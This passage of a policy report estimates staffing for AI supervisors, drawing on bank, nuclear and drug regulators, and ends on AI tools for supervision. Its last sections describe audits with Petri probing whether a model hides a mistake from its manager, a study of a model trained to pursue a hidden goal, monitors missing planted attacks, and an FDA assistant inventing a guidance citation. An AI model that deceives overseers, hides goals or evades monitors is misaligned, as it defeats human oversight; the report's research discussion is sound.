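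The NRC lost 7.4 percent of its staff in fiscal 2023, according to its Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024). If its inspectors leave at that rate, they stay an average of 13.5 years. The table applies the formula to an AI supervisor with 20 qualified staff and two years of training.

| Average service after qualifying | Leave each year | Trainees per qualified person | Trainees needed |
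|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 years (the NRC's rate) | 1.5 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 5 years | 4 | 0.40 | 8 |
| 3 years | 6.7 | 0.67 | 13 |
| 2 years | 10 | 1.00 | 20 |

At the NRC's turnover rate, training is a minor cost. But if people stay only three years, which is plausible for researchers whom several companies want to hire, the supervisor has to pay 33 people to have 20 who are qualified. If mentoring each of the 13 trainees takes a tenth of a qualified person's year, the supervisor also loses 1.3 FTE of qualified staff time.

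The formula assumes that every trainee finishes, and many don't. The FDIC Office of Inspector General reports that examiners with two years of training had a turnover rate of 15.4 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for other employees with two years of service. If 15.4 percent of trainees left each year of a three-and-a-half-year program, 56 percent would complete it. An agency that needed six new examiners a year would have to hire about 11.

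It also assumes a stable agency. Auditors reviewing the NRC's qualification programs looked at 148 people in jobs that require a qualification and found that 41 of them, or 28 percent, were still in training. In a steady state, the share would be about 13 percent. The sample wasn't random, but the gap is what one would expect after the NRC's 2023 hiring drive, when it recruited 281 people and lost 199.

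A new AI supervisor would be even further from a steady state, because at first it would have nobody to mentor new staff. The savings and loan supervisor that moved to Dallas in 1983 was left with two field agents for nearly 500 associations and took at least two years to rebuild its expertise, according to Bank Director. About 24 more associations failed as a result, at a cost of $5.4 billion.

### Pay, vacancies and departures

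In 2025 Anthropic advertised research posts at $315,000 to $560,000 a year, not counting shares. That December, OpenAI offered $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks from its models.

Public supervisors can't pay nearly as much. The main US federal pay scale topped out at $195,200 in 2025, although Congress lets the bank regulators set their own. The UK's AI Security Institute pays above the civil service scale by adding an allowance for technical skills. Its 2025 advertisements offered £65,000 to £145,000, with the allowance making up more than half of the pay at the top level. Even that top figure, about $190,000, was only about 60 percent of the bottom of Anthropic's range. Private evaluators pay somewhere in between. Apollo Research, for example, has advertised technical posts in London from about £100,000.

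The UK institute has still attracted senior people from the companies it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI. Some researchers will clearly accept less money for work they think matters, especially if it gives them early access to new models. It is less clear how many will do so for ten years, or for the duller parts of supervision, such as checking whether a firm has made the corrections it promised.

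The EU's AI Office has more rigid hiring rules. It generally hires only EU citizens, and it has hired many of its technology specialists as contract agents, whose contracts can last at most six years. Base pay for these jobs started at roughly €4,000 a month in 2024, before allowances. Euronews reported in mid-2025 that the Office still hadn't filled the post of lead scientific adviser, which it had advertised the year before, although its rules for general-purpose models were about to take effect.

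Neither body seems to report its turnover separately, so outsiders can't calculate its T/S. But contract agents can stay at most six years, which caps S. If they spend two years learning the job, they have at most four left, so there is at least one trainee for every two qualified agents.

Slow hiring adds to the problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took an average of 148 days to fill a post in fiscal 2023, while the government's goal was 80. If a post is empty that long after each departure and people stay for three years, 12 percent of posts are vacant at any time. Candidates may also take another offer while they wait. The NRC Office of the Inspector General couldn't tell how often this happens, because half of the agency's 161 records of declined offers included no useful explanation.

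Governments sometimes cause the departures themselves by offering staff incentives to leave, and they can't easily control who accepts. The FDIC lost 20 percent of its staff in 2025, largely through such incentives, and 17 percent of those who remained could retire in 2026, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026).

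Higher pay would recover part of its cost by reducing turnover. If training an AI supervisor costs $400,000, as it does for an FDIC examiner, the training cost per year of service is about $133,000 when people stay for three years and $30,000 when they stay for 13.5. An agency could therefore pay each qualified person about $100,000 more a year and break even if the raise reduced turnover to the NRC's level. The raise might not be enough to compete with offers that include shares in a fast-growing company.

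### Job prospects

An examiner who hopes to work for a bank has a reason not to antagonize it. This is the most familiar cause of regulatory capture, and GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) examined how well the OCC guards against it.

From 2015 to 2017, 610 people left the OCC for reasons other than retirement, and 86 of them told the agency they were going to a bank or a related company. Fifty-nine of the 86 had heard about the job through personal connections or from someone at the bank, in some cases its chief executive. When examiners join a bank they recently examined, a colleague is supposed to review their past work for signs of favoritism. GAO found that nobody had reviewed the work of three people who had worked on their new employer within the previous year. One of the 16 reviews that took place led to a referral to investigators.

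The OCC told GAO that it was actively managing the risk of capture. It measured that risk by the tone of its press coverage and by whether examiners changed banks on schedule, but it didn't analyze its own records of where people went. It disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations.

These are weaknesses in the safeguards, and GAO did not establish that the 86 had been lenient with anyone. Studies that tried to measure such favoritism have had mixed results.

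Some studies have found that evaluators favor the firms that later hire them. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. Before moving, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, but not those of the other companies they covered. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

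Other studies suggest that the prospect of a private job can make officials more diligent, because they want to show how good they are. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets. Those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the commission had generally pursued tougher cases, recovering more of the losses and naming the chief executive more often. In banking, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more supervisors left for the industry when enforcement was strict. That doesn't fit a simple trade of leniency for jobs, and it may be that banks most want people who understand the rules when enforcement is strict.

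The two sets of findings are compatible because the analysts and patent examiners favored particular future employers, while the lawyers were trying to impress law firms in general, none of which was the defendant. Supervision of frontier AI developers looks more like the first situation. There are only a handful of these developers, so the firm a supervisor investigates today is one of the few that could triple their salary next year. Supervisors of deployers have many more possible employers, so they have less reason to please any one of them.

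### Shared outlook

Supervisors can also go easy on a firm without wanting anything from it. GAO (2019) calls this "cultural capture" and attributes it mainly to shared education or experience. GAO reports that the New York Fed reviewed its own conduct after the 2008 financial crisis and concluded that deference to the banks had kept it from strictly enforcing some requirements.

The NRC tries to limit this at nuclear plants by discouraging resident inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant employees and by requiring inspectors to disclose any existing relationships. This is a sacrifice for the many inspectors who live in the same small communities as plant employees. Yet the agency hires from the nuclear industry and the Navy's reactor program, so it doesn't treat a shared background as disqualifying.

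An AI supervisor could hardly avoid hiring people who share a background with the staff they supervise, because most people who understand frontier models learned about them at a developer or alongside people who now work at one. It could at least hire from several developers and also recruit auditors and security experts from other industries, who are less likely to consider a practice normal just because every AI company does it.

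### What the remedies cost

The table estimates the labor that five safeguards would add for a team of 20 qualified people who stay three years on average. Its other assumptions are invented but plausible.

| Safeguard | Assumption | Added FTE per year |
|---|---|---|
| Moving staff to another firm every five years | Half speed for the first six months | up to 1.0 |
| Paid year off before joining a developer | Applies to everyone who leaves | 6.7, all of it unworked |
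| Review of a departing employee's work | 40 hours each | 0.2 |
| Same question put to several developers | 300 hours of comparison, once a year | 0.2 |
| Second team repeats a tenth of examinations | Examinations take half of staff time | 1.0 |

Rotating supervisors between firms takes few resources, but it may have little effect. The OCC moves the examiner in charge of a large bank every five years, and the NRC lets resident inspectors stay at one plant for up to seven years. If supervisors leave at a constant rate and stay an average of three years, fewer than one in five would reach a five-year limit. A two-year limit would affect more of them, but they would spend a quarter of each posting learning the firm.

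Agencies also exempt many staff from rotation. The OCC's rule covered only 23 percent of its large-bank staff in 2018, and a team leader could satisfy it by switching subjects at the same bank. GAO found in 2024 that the FDIC didn't require the managers who oversee its large-bank cases to rotate, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

Cooling-off periods address job prospects more directly. A senior examiner at the OCC can't take pay from a bank for a year after leaving if they were responsible for that bank for at least two months of their final year. The OCC's best-paid officials can join a bank immediately, but for a year they can't lobby the OCC on its behalf. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2022), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found that federal salaries bunch just below the level at which this lobbying ban starts, apparently because some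 officials give up raises to avoid the ban.

An unpaid ban takes up no agency staff hours, but GAO warns that too many restrictions shrink the pool of people willing to take the job. A year away from frontier models would also leave a researcher badly out of date, which makes the ban more effective but recruitment harder. Paying people during that year would make recruitment easier but cost a third of the qualified team's payroll. An agency could reduce that cost by covering only those who led the work on the developer they want to join.

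Asking several developers the same question guards against capture and also exposes weak answers. If four developers can show how often their monitors miss a planted attack and the fifth cannot, the fifth developer's supervisors have to explain why they accepted that. Comparing the answers takes few hours once each team has examined its developer, but the teams have to do their examinations at about the same time.

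The best evidence for a second team comes from state-chartered banks in the US. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many of these banks on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal supervisors downgraded these banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Since the schedule decides who examines a bank in a given year, the difference must come largely from the supervisors rather than the banks. Taking turns adds few examination hours, because each visit replaces one by the other agency. But both agencies have to keep people who understand the bank, and few governments have managed to assemble even one such team for frontier AI.

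## An estimate of the staff needed for each AI firm

Governments have published few estimates of how many people AI supervision needs, and most concern the many firms that sell or use AI systems rather than the few that build frontier models. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time equivalent staff (FTE), depending on how much of the work existing authorities could absorb. It expected coordination at EU level to need about 10 more. For 27 countries, that gives a total of 37 to 685 FTE.

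The Commission noted that data protection authorities usually had 20 to 60 staff in small countries and 150 to 250 in large ones, though Germany had about 700. It thought that checking systems before they went on sale would not change the total staff needed much, because a country that skipped those checks would have more incidents to deal with later.

### What Germany expects to need

Germany's bill for applying the AI Act, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), contains a much more detailed estimate. Its best-known figure is 43 posts at the Bundesnetzagentur, 33.2 for specialists and 9.8 for support staff. This federal agency regulates networks such as electricity and telecoms, and will also be the main supervisor of AI systems.

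The bill also lists the minutes each authority expects to spend on each task. The table adds them up and converts them to posts at 1,600 hours each, the rate that the bill's figures imply.

| Authority | Hours per year | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 68,800 | 43 |
| BaFin, the financial supervisor | 31,800 | 20 |
| Five other federal bodies | 53,000 | 33 |
| State authorities | 369,200 | 231 |
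| **Total** | **522,800** | **327** |

The total staff estimate is 13 times the top of the Commission's range for one country, and the Bundesnetzagentur accounts for 13 percent of it. The states do most of the work, through inspectors who already check products such as machinery and will have to check any AI inside them too. Supervision would cost about €49 million a year, or €150,000 per FTE.

The authorities also expect to use staff of different grades. BaFin plans to do 99 percent of its market surveillance with staff in the top civil service grade, which normally requires a master's degree. The states plan to do 86 percent of theirs with staff in the grade below. The lower grade may be enough for routine product checks, but a fault in a machine's AI could be as hard to find as one in a bank's credit model.

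The method has weaknesses, most of which the government admits. Officials surveyed states that do 76.5 percent of all state market surveillance and scaled up the answers. Federal agencies had no similar earlier work to draw on and could not describe a typical case, so most gave a single total for the year. Readers therefore cannot calculate the hours per firm from the bill. The estimate also omits some tasks because EU law, not the German bill, creates them. The council that reviews the cost of new German laws accepted the method but called the figures especially uncertain, and it wants the national statistics office to measure the real cost soon.

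Staffing estimates are uncertain. An earlier draft of the law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz and Bundesministerium der Justiz), gave the Bundesnetzagentur 129 posts by 2027, three times as many as the later version, for broadly similar duties. The digital industry association BVDW doubted that the agency could fill them. Its *Stellungnahme zur nationalen Durchfuehrung der KI Verordnung* (2025) pointed to the shortage of AI specialists and warned that building up expertise at several authorities at once would make it worse. The upper house of parliament approved the law in July 2026 (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, 2026).

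The Netherlands plans to divide the work even further, among ten authorities, with its data protection authority and its digital infrastructure inspectorate coordinating the rest. Dividing the work raises the minimum number of staff. If each authority needs at least one person who can test a model, one security expert and one lawyer, the country needs at least 30 people before it can start examining firms.

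US states have mostly not specified how many supervisors each AI firm needs. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have created a nine-member board to approve regulations and required developers to hire outside auditors, so private firms would have supplied most of the labor. The laws that California and New York have since passed don't set a number.

### Sixteen people for one frontier developer

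The German figures leave out frontier models because the EU's AI Office supervises those. An estimate for a frontier developer has to start from a list of tasks, as the NRC's inspection program does. The frequency of each task and the hours it takes are assumptions in the table below.

| Task | Number per year | Hours each | Total hours | Direct FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a major release | 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 6.8 |
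| Monitoring the company all year | 5 people | 1,481 | 7,405 | 5.0 |
| Examining one subject in depth | 3 | 1,500 | 4,500 | 3.0 |
| Investigating an incident | 10 | 150 | 1,500 | 1.0 |
| **All tasks** | | | **23,405** | **15.8** |

At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's full rate of $337 an hour, this work would cost $7.9 million a year, or about $500,000 per direct FTE, including overhead. The rate mostly excludes the cost of contractors who work directly on a case, which the commission generally bills separately. An AI supervisor would have to add that cost and the cost of the computing power it needs to test models.

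Those extras could be large. The budget of the UK's AI Security Institute is as much as £660,000 (about $865,000) per member of technical staff, though some of that pays for research. At that rate, the same team would cost $13.7 million.

Better pay would add less. The NRC's rate includes about $228,000 per direct FTE for pay and benefits. Raising that to $315,000, the bottom of Anthropic's advertised range for researchers in 2025, would add $1.4 million a year.

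The team would also need trainees to replace staff who leave. If staff take two years to train and stay for three years once qualified, maintaining a team of 16 qualified staff requires about 11 trainees at any time. Trainees can do only part of the work.

### Changing the assumptions

Evidence from AI firms and from older regimes can replace some of these guesses or at least set limits on them.

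Stein and colleagues estimate that attacking one high-risk model, only one part of a release review, would take 10 to 100 FTE for a month, or 1,230 to 12,300 hours. By comparison, the FDA records an average of 7,849 hours for a major drug application. A reasonable minimum for monitoring is two people per firm, the number of resident inspectors at a nuclear plant. The New York Fed spent about 60 percent of its supervisory time on monitoring, which would be about 13 of the 21 people at each of the largest firms it supervised.

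The best evidence from AI itself is on in-depth examinations. The two people who attacked OpenAI's monitoring system for three weeks spent a combined total of about 170 productive hours on it. Apollo Research's six people will spend about 2,960 over four months if they work on the assessment full time.

The staff needed to handle incidents is the hardest to estimate. Reading 13 of the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in would take one person 650 hours if each was a million tokens long.

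The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. Where no source sets a limit, the values are guesses.

| Input | Starting value | Low value | FTE | High value | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per year | 4 | 2 | 12.4 | 8 | 22.6 |
| Hours per release | 2,500 | 1,230 | 12.4 | 7,849 | 30.3 |
| People monitoring | 5 | 2 | 12.8 | 13 | 23.8 |
| Examinations per year | 3 | 1 | 13.8 | 6 | 18.8 |
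| Hours per examination | 1,500 | 170 | 13.1 | 2,960 | 18.8 |
| Incidents per year | 10 | 2 | 15.0 | 50 | 19.9 |
| Hours per incident | 150 | 40 | 15.1 | 650 | 19.2 |

The developer would need 4 people if every input took its low value and about 90 if every input took its high value. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how little anyone knows yet. The hours per release affect the estimate most, and they would be easy to measure. METR and the other evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI could record their time by task and publish the totals without revealing anything confidential.

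An estimate that relies more on sources gives a figure higher than 16. It assumes that one of the four releases is a wholly new model and takes as long as a major drug application, and that the other three are updates that take 2,922 hours each, the FDA's average for lesser applications. It also assumes that six people monitor the company, as many as METR has at Anthropic, and that each of the three examinations takes as long as Apollo's. The ten incidents stay at 150 hours.

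This version also counts the time needed to check corrections. The New York Fed made about 1,500 demands in just under four years. Its staff totals imply that it supervised about nine firms, so each received roughly 40 demands a year. At an assumed 30 hours per correction, that adds 1,200 hours. The total is about 37,100 hours, or 25 direct FTE, at a cost of $12.5 million.

Supervising ten such developers would take between 158 and 250 direct FTE. The EU's AI Office had a little over 125 staff of all kinds in 2025, so it could not have supervised ten developers at this level even if all its staff had done nothing else.

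An estimate of 16 to 25 full-time equivalent staff (FTE) per AI firm is close to the New York Fed's 21 FTE per large bank. It is three to five times the 5.3 FTE that the FDA records for one major application, and about half to three-quarters of the 33 FTE per application in the FDA's whole drug program. Baseline inspection of a two-reactor nuclear site takes 0.8 FTE, but the NRC's reactor safety program has 26 direct FTE for every two reactors.

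The match with banks is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the inputs come from bank supervision. The total may also count some work twice. People who monitor a developer all year will already know much of what they need for a release review, so they could finish it in fewer hours than a stranger would.

### When a review has to finish in 60 days

In November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. One person has about 243 productive hours in 60 days and 365 in 90. A 2,500-hour review would therefore take about ten people to finish in 60 days, or seven in 90. A 7,849-hour review would take about 32 people in 60 days, or 22 in 90.

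The team of 16 has five people monitoring and 11 for everything else. During a 60-day review, almost all of the 11 would be working on the release. With four releases a year, reviews would take up 240 days out of 365, so about two-thirds of incidents would arrive when hardly anyone was free to investigate them. The team has enough hours over the whole year, and it could put off examinations until a review was over, but not an incident in which an AI agent was still inside another company's systems.

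Several developers could share a pool of reviewers. Suppose ten developers each have four releases a year, and the 60-day reviews start at random times. On average, between six and seven reviews would be under way at once, which takes 68 people. To have enough reviewers at least 95 percent of the time, a shared pool would have to handle 11 reviews at once, which takes 113 people. Ten separate teams that each met the same standard would need 205 people in total.

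The real saving would probably be smaller, because rival developers often release models close together. Reviewers who move between developers also know each developer less well. A sensible compromise might be to assign each member of the monitoring staff to one developer and share the reviewers.

Time limits can also come with limits on fees. Since August 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has capped the fees for requested work that ends in a final safety evaluation, such as many license reviews, to make costs predictable and reviews more efficient. If an AI supervisor could charge for only 2,500 hours at the NRC's rate, it would receive about $840,000 per release. A review that needed 7,849 hours would leave it $1.8 million short, which would give its managers a reason to end the review early.

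### Ten thousand deployers

A supervisor that checked 10,000 deployers for 40 hours each every three years would need 133,000 staff hours a year. That equals 90 direct full-time-equivalent staff (FTE) and $45 million a year at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) hourly rate. If each deployer instead got the 1,245 hours a year that NRC staff proposed for a nuclear site, the supervisor would need 8,400 direct FTE and $4.2 billion a year. For comparison, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had fewer than 3,500 staff in 2025.

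An inspector can do a basic check of a firm in forty hours. They could spend a day reading the firm's policies and logs, a day interviewing the people who oversee the system, and a day reviewing 100 of its decisions at five minutes each. The remaining two days would go to testing the system and writing up the results. If the system gets 1 percent of its decisions badly wrong, a sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one such error.

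Most deployers probably don't need a visit every three years, and a few need much more. It makes sense to sort deployers into tiers by how much harm they could do, and to check only a random sample of the lowest tier. The tiers below are invented, except for the figure of 300 hours, which is roughly the time the Federal Reserve spent each year supervising a holding company with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets.

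| Tier | Firms | Attention | Hours per year | Direct FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 300 hours every year | 30,000 | 20 |
| Medium risk | 900 | 40 hours every year | 36,000 | 24 |
| Low risk | 9,000 | 40 hours for a random 5 percent | 18,000 | 12 |
| **All** | **10,000** | | **84,000** | **57** |

This takes 33 fewer people than visiting every firm every three years, and the supervisor could assign those 33 to follow up complaints and incidents. The hundred riskiest firms each get 300 hours a year instead of an average of 13.

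Random checks are good for measuring how common a problem is, but much worse at finding particular offenders. If 5 percent of the 9,000 low-risk firms broke the rules, a year's sample of 450 would usually give an estimate between 3 and 7 percent. But a low-risk firm could expect a visit about once in 20 years. If ten of these firms were doing serious harm, a year's sample would have only a 40 percent chance of including any of them.

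Placing firms in the right tier also depends on accurate information. Firms would mostly describe their own use of AI, and that use can change within weeks. A firm can outgrow its tier before supervisors adjust their oversight, as Silicon Valley Bank did. Size can also be a poor guide to the right tier, because a small company may run software that screens job applicants for hundreds of employers.

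Checking firms one at a time is wasteful when many of them use the same product. If 3,000 clinics bought the same software for reading scans, a 40-hour visit to each would take 120,000 hours, while supervisors could find a fault they all share in an assumed 500 hours at the supplier. But tests at the supplier wouldn't reveal a clinic where the doctors approve every result without looking, so supervisors would still need to visit some clinics.

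Germany seems to expect more work than this. Its authorities plan to spend about 335,000 hours a year on market surveillance alone, which would allow nearly 8,400 checks of 40 hours each. Nobody can tell whether that is enough without a count of the firms and products they will cover.

### How far the older regimes can guide AI

Specialists broadly accept certain measures of safety for banks, nuclear plants and drugs, such as a bank's capital or the survival of patients in a trial, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Without one, each review takes longer and nobody can calculate what an extra supervisor achieves. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend could calculate this for banks because they had a record of which ones got into trouble. For AI developers, the estimate can only give the labor that a list of tasks would take, without establishing that the list is long enough to keep anyone safe.

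Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, think, like Wills, that it is too early for detailed rules, even though broad principles take more labor to enforce. They recommend that governments start with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier AI safely, and watch closely how developers comply. They think more of the principles should become rules as knowledge improves.

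If Schuett and colleagues are right, supervision will need the most people per developer at the beginning. A standard set of tests that cut a release review from 7,849 hours to 2,500 would reduce the labor for four releases from 21 FTE to 7. Governments, however, tend to start with a small office and add staff later. Their argument depends on regulators being better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If that is wrong, a supervisor could rely more on fixed rules from the start and employ fewer people.

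AI also changes faster than the older industries. A developer that updated its models every week would have no clear releases to review, and most of the work would shift to monitoring. Supervisors would also need more study time to keep up. Another 200 hours of study a year would cut each person's productive hours from 1,481 to 1,281. Five people monitoring would cover fewer hours, and the other tasks in the original estimate would need 12.5 FTE instead of 10.8. Recorded hours need to replace an estimate like this one every year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly sets its productive hours from a rolling average of the hours its staff worked.

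A regulator can dedicate a team to each frontier developer only while there are few of them, and that may not last. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that regulators have quietly relied on the enormous cost of pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, to limit the number of companies they must watch. If developers found cheaper ways to improve their models, many more companies could reach the frontier, and the AI Office would have to spread its staff across all of them. At 16 direct FTE each, 30 developers would need about 470 people.

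The few developers that exist are also very large, and a single figure per developer doesn't account for the differences between them. A bank ten times as large as another needs about four times the hours of supervision. If the same were true of AI developers, and a small one needed 16 people, one ten times its size would need about 64. It isn't obvious how to measure a developer's size. The number of users matters for some risks, but a company with few customers could still do dangerous things with a model it used only internally.

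The older figures also reflect what governments chose to pay for, which may differ from what the work needed, and an AI supervisor that copied them would adopt those political choices. The NRC cut its baseline inspection hours by 42 percent in 2026 without being able to establish how many hours effective inspection takes. Germany's planned staff at the Bundesnetzagentur fell by two-thirds between two drafts.

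A government could also meet a staffing target and still not supervise anyone, if it lacks the legal powers to do so. Headcount is easy to announce and compare, while legal powers are harder to obtain and more likely to provoke a fight with the companies, but the powers are more necessary. A small team that can demand any document can choose the most important ones. If a developer is allowed to refuse to hand over the records of a training run, a team of 25 will learn no more from those records than a team of five.

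## Which supervisory work AI can do and how much time it saves

The estimate of 16 to 25 full-time staff per frontier developer is based mostly on hours people worked with little help from AI. Supervisors now have AI tools for much of their reading, searching and drafting, and developers and evaluators use AI to test models. These tools are clearly fast, but supervisors have published far more descriptions of the tools than measurements of the time saved.

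### Hsu's three levels

Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC from 2021 to early 2025, thinks supervisors must "10x", meaning cover more ground, faster and better, even as their headcount falls. His essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research group at the London School of Economics, is mainly about examinations. A team of up to a dozen people can spend six to twelve weeks on one. Twelve people working for twelve weeks put in about 4,100 productive hours, nearly three times what the estimate for an AI developer allowed for examining one subject. Examinations also follow a rigid procedure, so a team can't easily give a small issue only brief attention.

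Hsu would sort supervisory work into three levels. Automated monitoring would cover checklist items and required documents. Continuous monitoring would rely on the bank's own risk reports and internal audits. Examiners would reserve full examinations for higher risks, such as a bank that looks different from its peers.

At an AI developer, software could check that every release had a signed approval. Supervisors with AI tools could follow the results of the developer's own safety tests through the year. That would leave examinations for harder questions, such as whether a monitor would catch an agent trying to evade it.

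Much of the saving in this plan comes from holding fewer examinations. Better software alone won't reduce their number at the largest US banks, where a problem found in monitoring usually still needs an examination before the bank must act.

### Reading filings and comparing firms

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has built an unusually wide set of tools, described in *Artificial intelligence and supervision* (Machado, 2025). Athena searches and summarizes millions of pages and shows its sources. Heimdall translates the questionnaires that banks submit about proposed managers and directors, and highlights passages for a person to review. Navi maps the ownership and funding links between companies, and Delphi combines market indicators with social media to give early warning of trouble at a bank.

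Another tool, Medusa, gathers supervisors' findings and the corrections they have demanded. Comparing these across banks by hand is slow, and the Greek news site iefimerida.gr reported in September that the ECB was turning to AI for the comparison (*ΕΚΤ*, 2026).

The ECB's published figures mostly concern adoption. Elizabeth McCaul, then a member of its supervisory board, counted 14 applications and platforms with more than 3,500 users, according to PostTrade 360. Machado, who sits on the same board, says the tools save time but doesn't say how many hours. He says the main gain is quality, because supervisors can read more and connect more sources. The ECB plans to use the gains to work on its priorities and on new risks, so its headcount might not fall even if the tools worked very well.

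In the World Bank paper *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025) think AI can take over most of the simple work that comes before a judgment, such as collecting, validating and cross-checking data. They expect people to keep making the critical decisions even in the long term. They also note that many supervisors still collect data by email or in fixed templates, and that without the underlying raw data the benefits of AI would be marginal at best. A new supervisor of AI could avoid this problem by requiring developers to supply logs in a standard format from the start.

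The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff used AI to help find overlapping inspection procedures in their own rulebook. AI is well suited to this task because it only has to suggest which procedures look alike, and inspectors who know them can quickly check its suggestions. It is hard to say how much work the tools saved, because many people also contributed to the review. The proposed cut in inspection hours doesn't measure that saving either, because it came from inspecting less rather than from doing the same inspections faster.

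### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant for all its staff, in June 2025. According to the FDA, Elsa could summarize reports of side effects, compare drug labels, write code and help choose which sites to inspect. The agency said Elsa was already shortening scientific evaluations, but it didn't say by how much.

The best-known figure comes from Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, who said a reviewer had told him that a job of two to three days now took six minutes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*). With eight-hour days, that is 160 to 240 times as fast. But this is one person's account of one job, and it leaves out how long the reviewer spent checking the result. If checking took four hours, the job would be only about four to six times as fast.

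Another reviewer told Al-Faruque about using Elsa to question test reports and compare them with international standards, then checking the answers and finding two minor mistakes. A reviewer told NOTUS, for *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'*, that Elsa had cited an FDA guidance document so believably that colleagues went looking for it, but it didn't exist. That reviewer stopped using Elsa for letters that cite guidance, presumably because checking every citation took more time than the drafting saved. Gizmodo repeats an FDA employee's remark to CNN that anything "you don't have time to double-check is unreliable."

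These accounts predate May 2026, when the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and merged more than 40 data sources into one platform. It began connecting that platform to Elsa so that staff no longer have to upload each document. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant, who could search earlier applications, trial results and reports of side effects all at once. The FDA had also switched Elsa's underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. Athni still warns that the time needed to verify errors could make reviews longer.

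Neither staffing figures nor counts of AI uses show how much time the FDA's AI assistant, Elsa, saves. The agency still had over 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*), but it lost so many people in 2025 that it could be short of staff even if Elsa saved a great deal of time. The number of AI uses the FDA reported rose by 148 percent from 2024 to 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*), but that figure doesn't measure hours saved.

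A convincing test would randomly assign reviewers to work with or without Elsa, give them similar applications, and record all their hours, including time spent on corrections. Neither the FDA nor the ECB seems to have published such a test. In *Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI*, Proestel, Jeng and colleagues (2025), a team of FDA staff and IBM researchers, tested five models on questions about the agency's guidance documents, but they set out to measure whether the answers were correct, not how much time the models saved.

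Experiments on other kinds of work have produced very different results. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half took 40 percent less time and wrote better. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks in software they knew well, and allowed AI on a random half of the tasks. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. Today's models would do much better than those of early 2025, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason not to rely on estimates by an agency or its staff of how much time a tool saves.

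### Automated audits of AI models

Supervisors of AI would have to find out how a model behaves across thousands of situations, a task that supervisors of banks and drug companies don't have. AI already does much of this work. Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for this, in October 2025.

To start an audit with Petri, a person writes a short instruction, such as to see whether a model will hide a mistake from its manager. An "auditor" model turns the instruction into a scenario and plays the other parts, inventing the manager's messages and the contents of any files. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for things like deception. People read the transcripts with the worst scores, decide whether the problem is real, and write new instructions based on what they saw.

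Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions, which makes at least 1,554 conversations. Suppose a person would need half an hour to conduct each one, or 777 hours in all. With Petri, writing each instruction might take 20 minutes and reading each of the worst 5 percent of transcripts might take 15 minutes, for a total of about 56 hours. These times are invented, but they show why developers and evaluators have adopted such tools. The UK's AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute also publishes Inspect, free software for running large batches of tests.

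AI can also search the logs of agents' work. Transluce's Docent, for example, lets a user ask a question about a large collection of transcripts and sorts the answers into groups. After the Hugging Face break-in, a search that picked out the most suspicious 1 percent of the text could have cut tens of thousands of hours of reading to hundreds, but the investigators would have had to trust that it missed nothing important in the other 99 percent.

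Open-ended investigation is harder to automate. Two studies allow a rough comparison between people and an AI agent. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams of researchers to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later gave the same problem to an AI agent, which solved it in 13 percent of attempts. When they pooled the findings of many attempts, the rate rose to 42 percent. Newer agents would probably do better, and an agent can make a hundred attempts overnight, but a person would still have to work out which of the hundred reports was right.

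### How much labor remains

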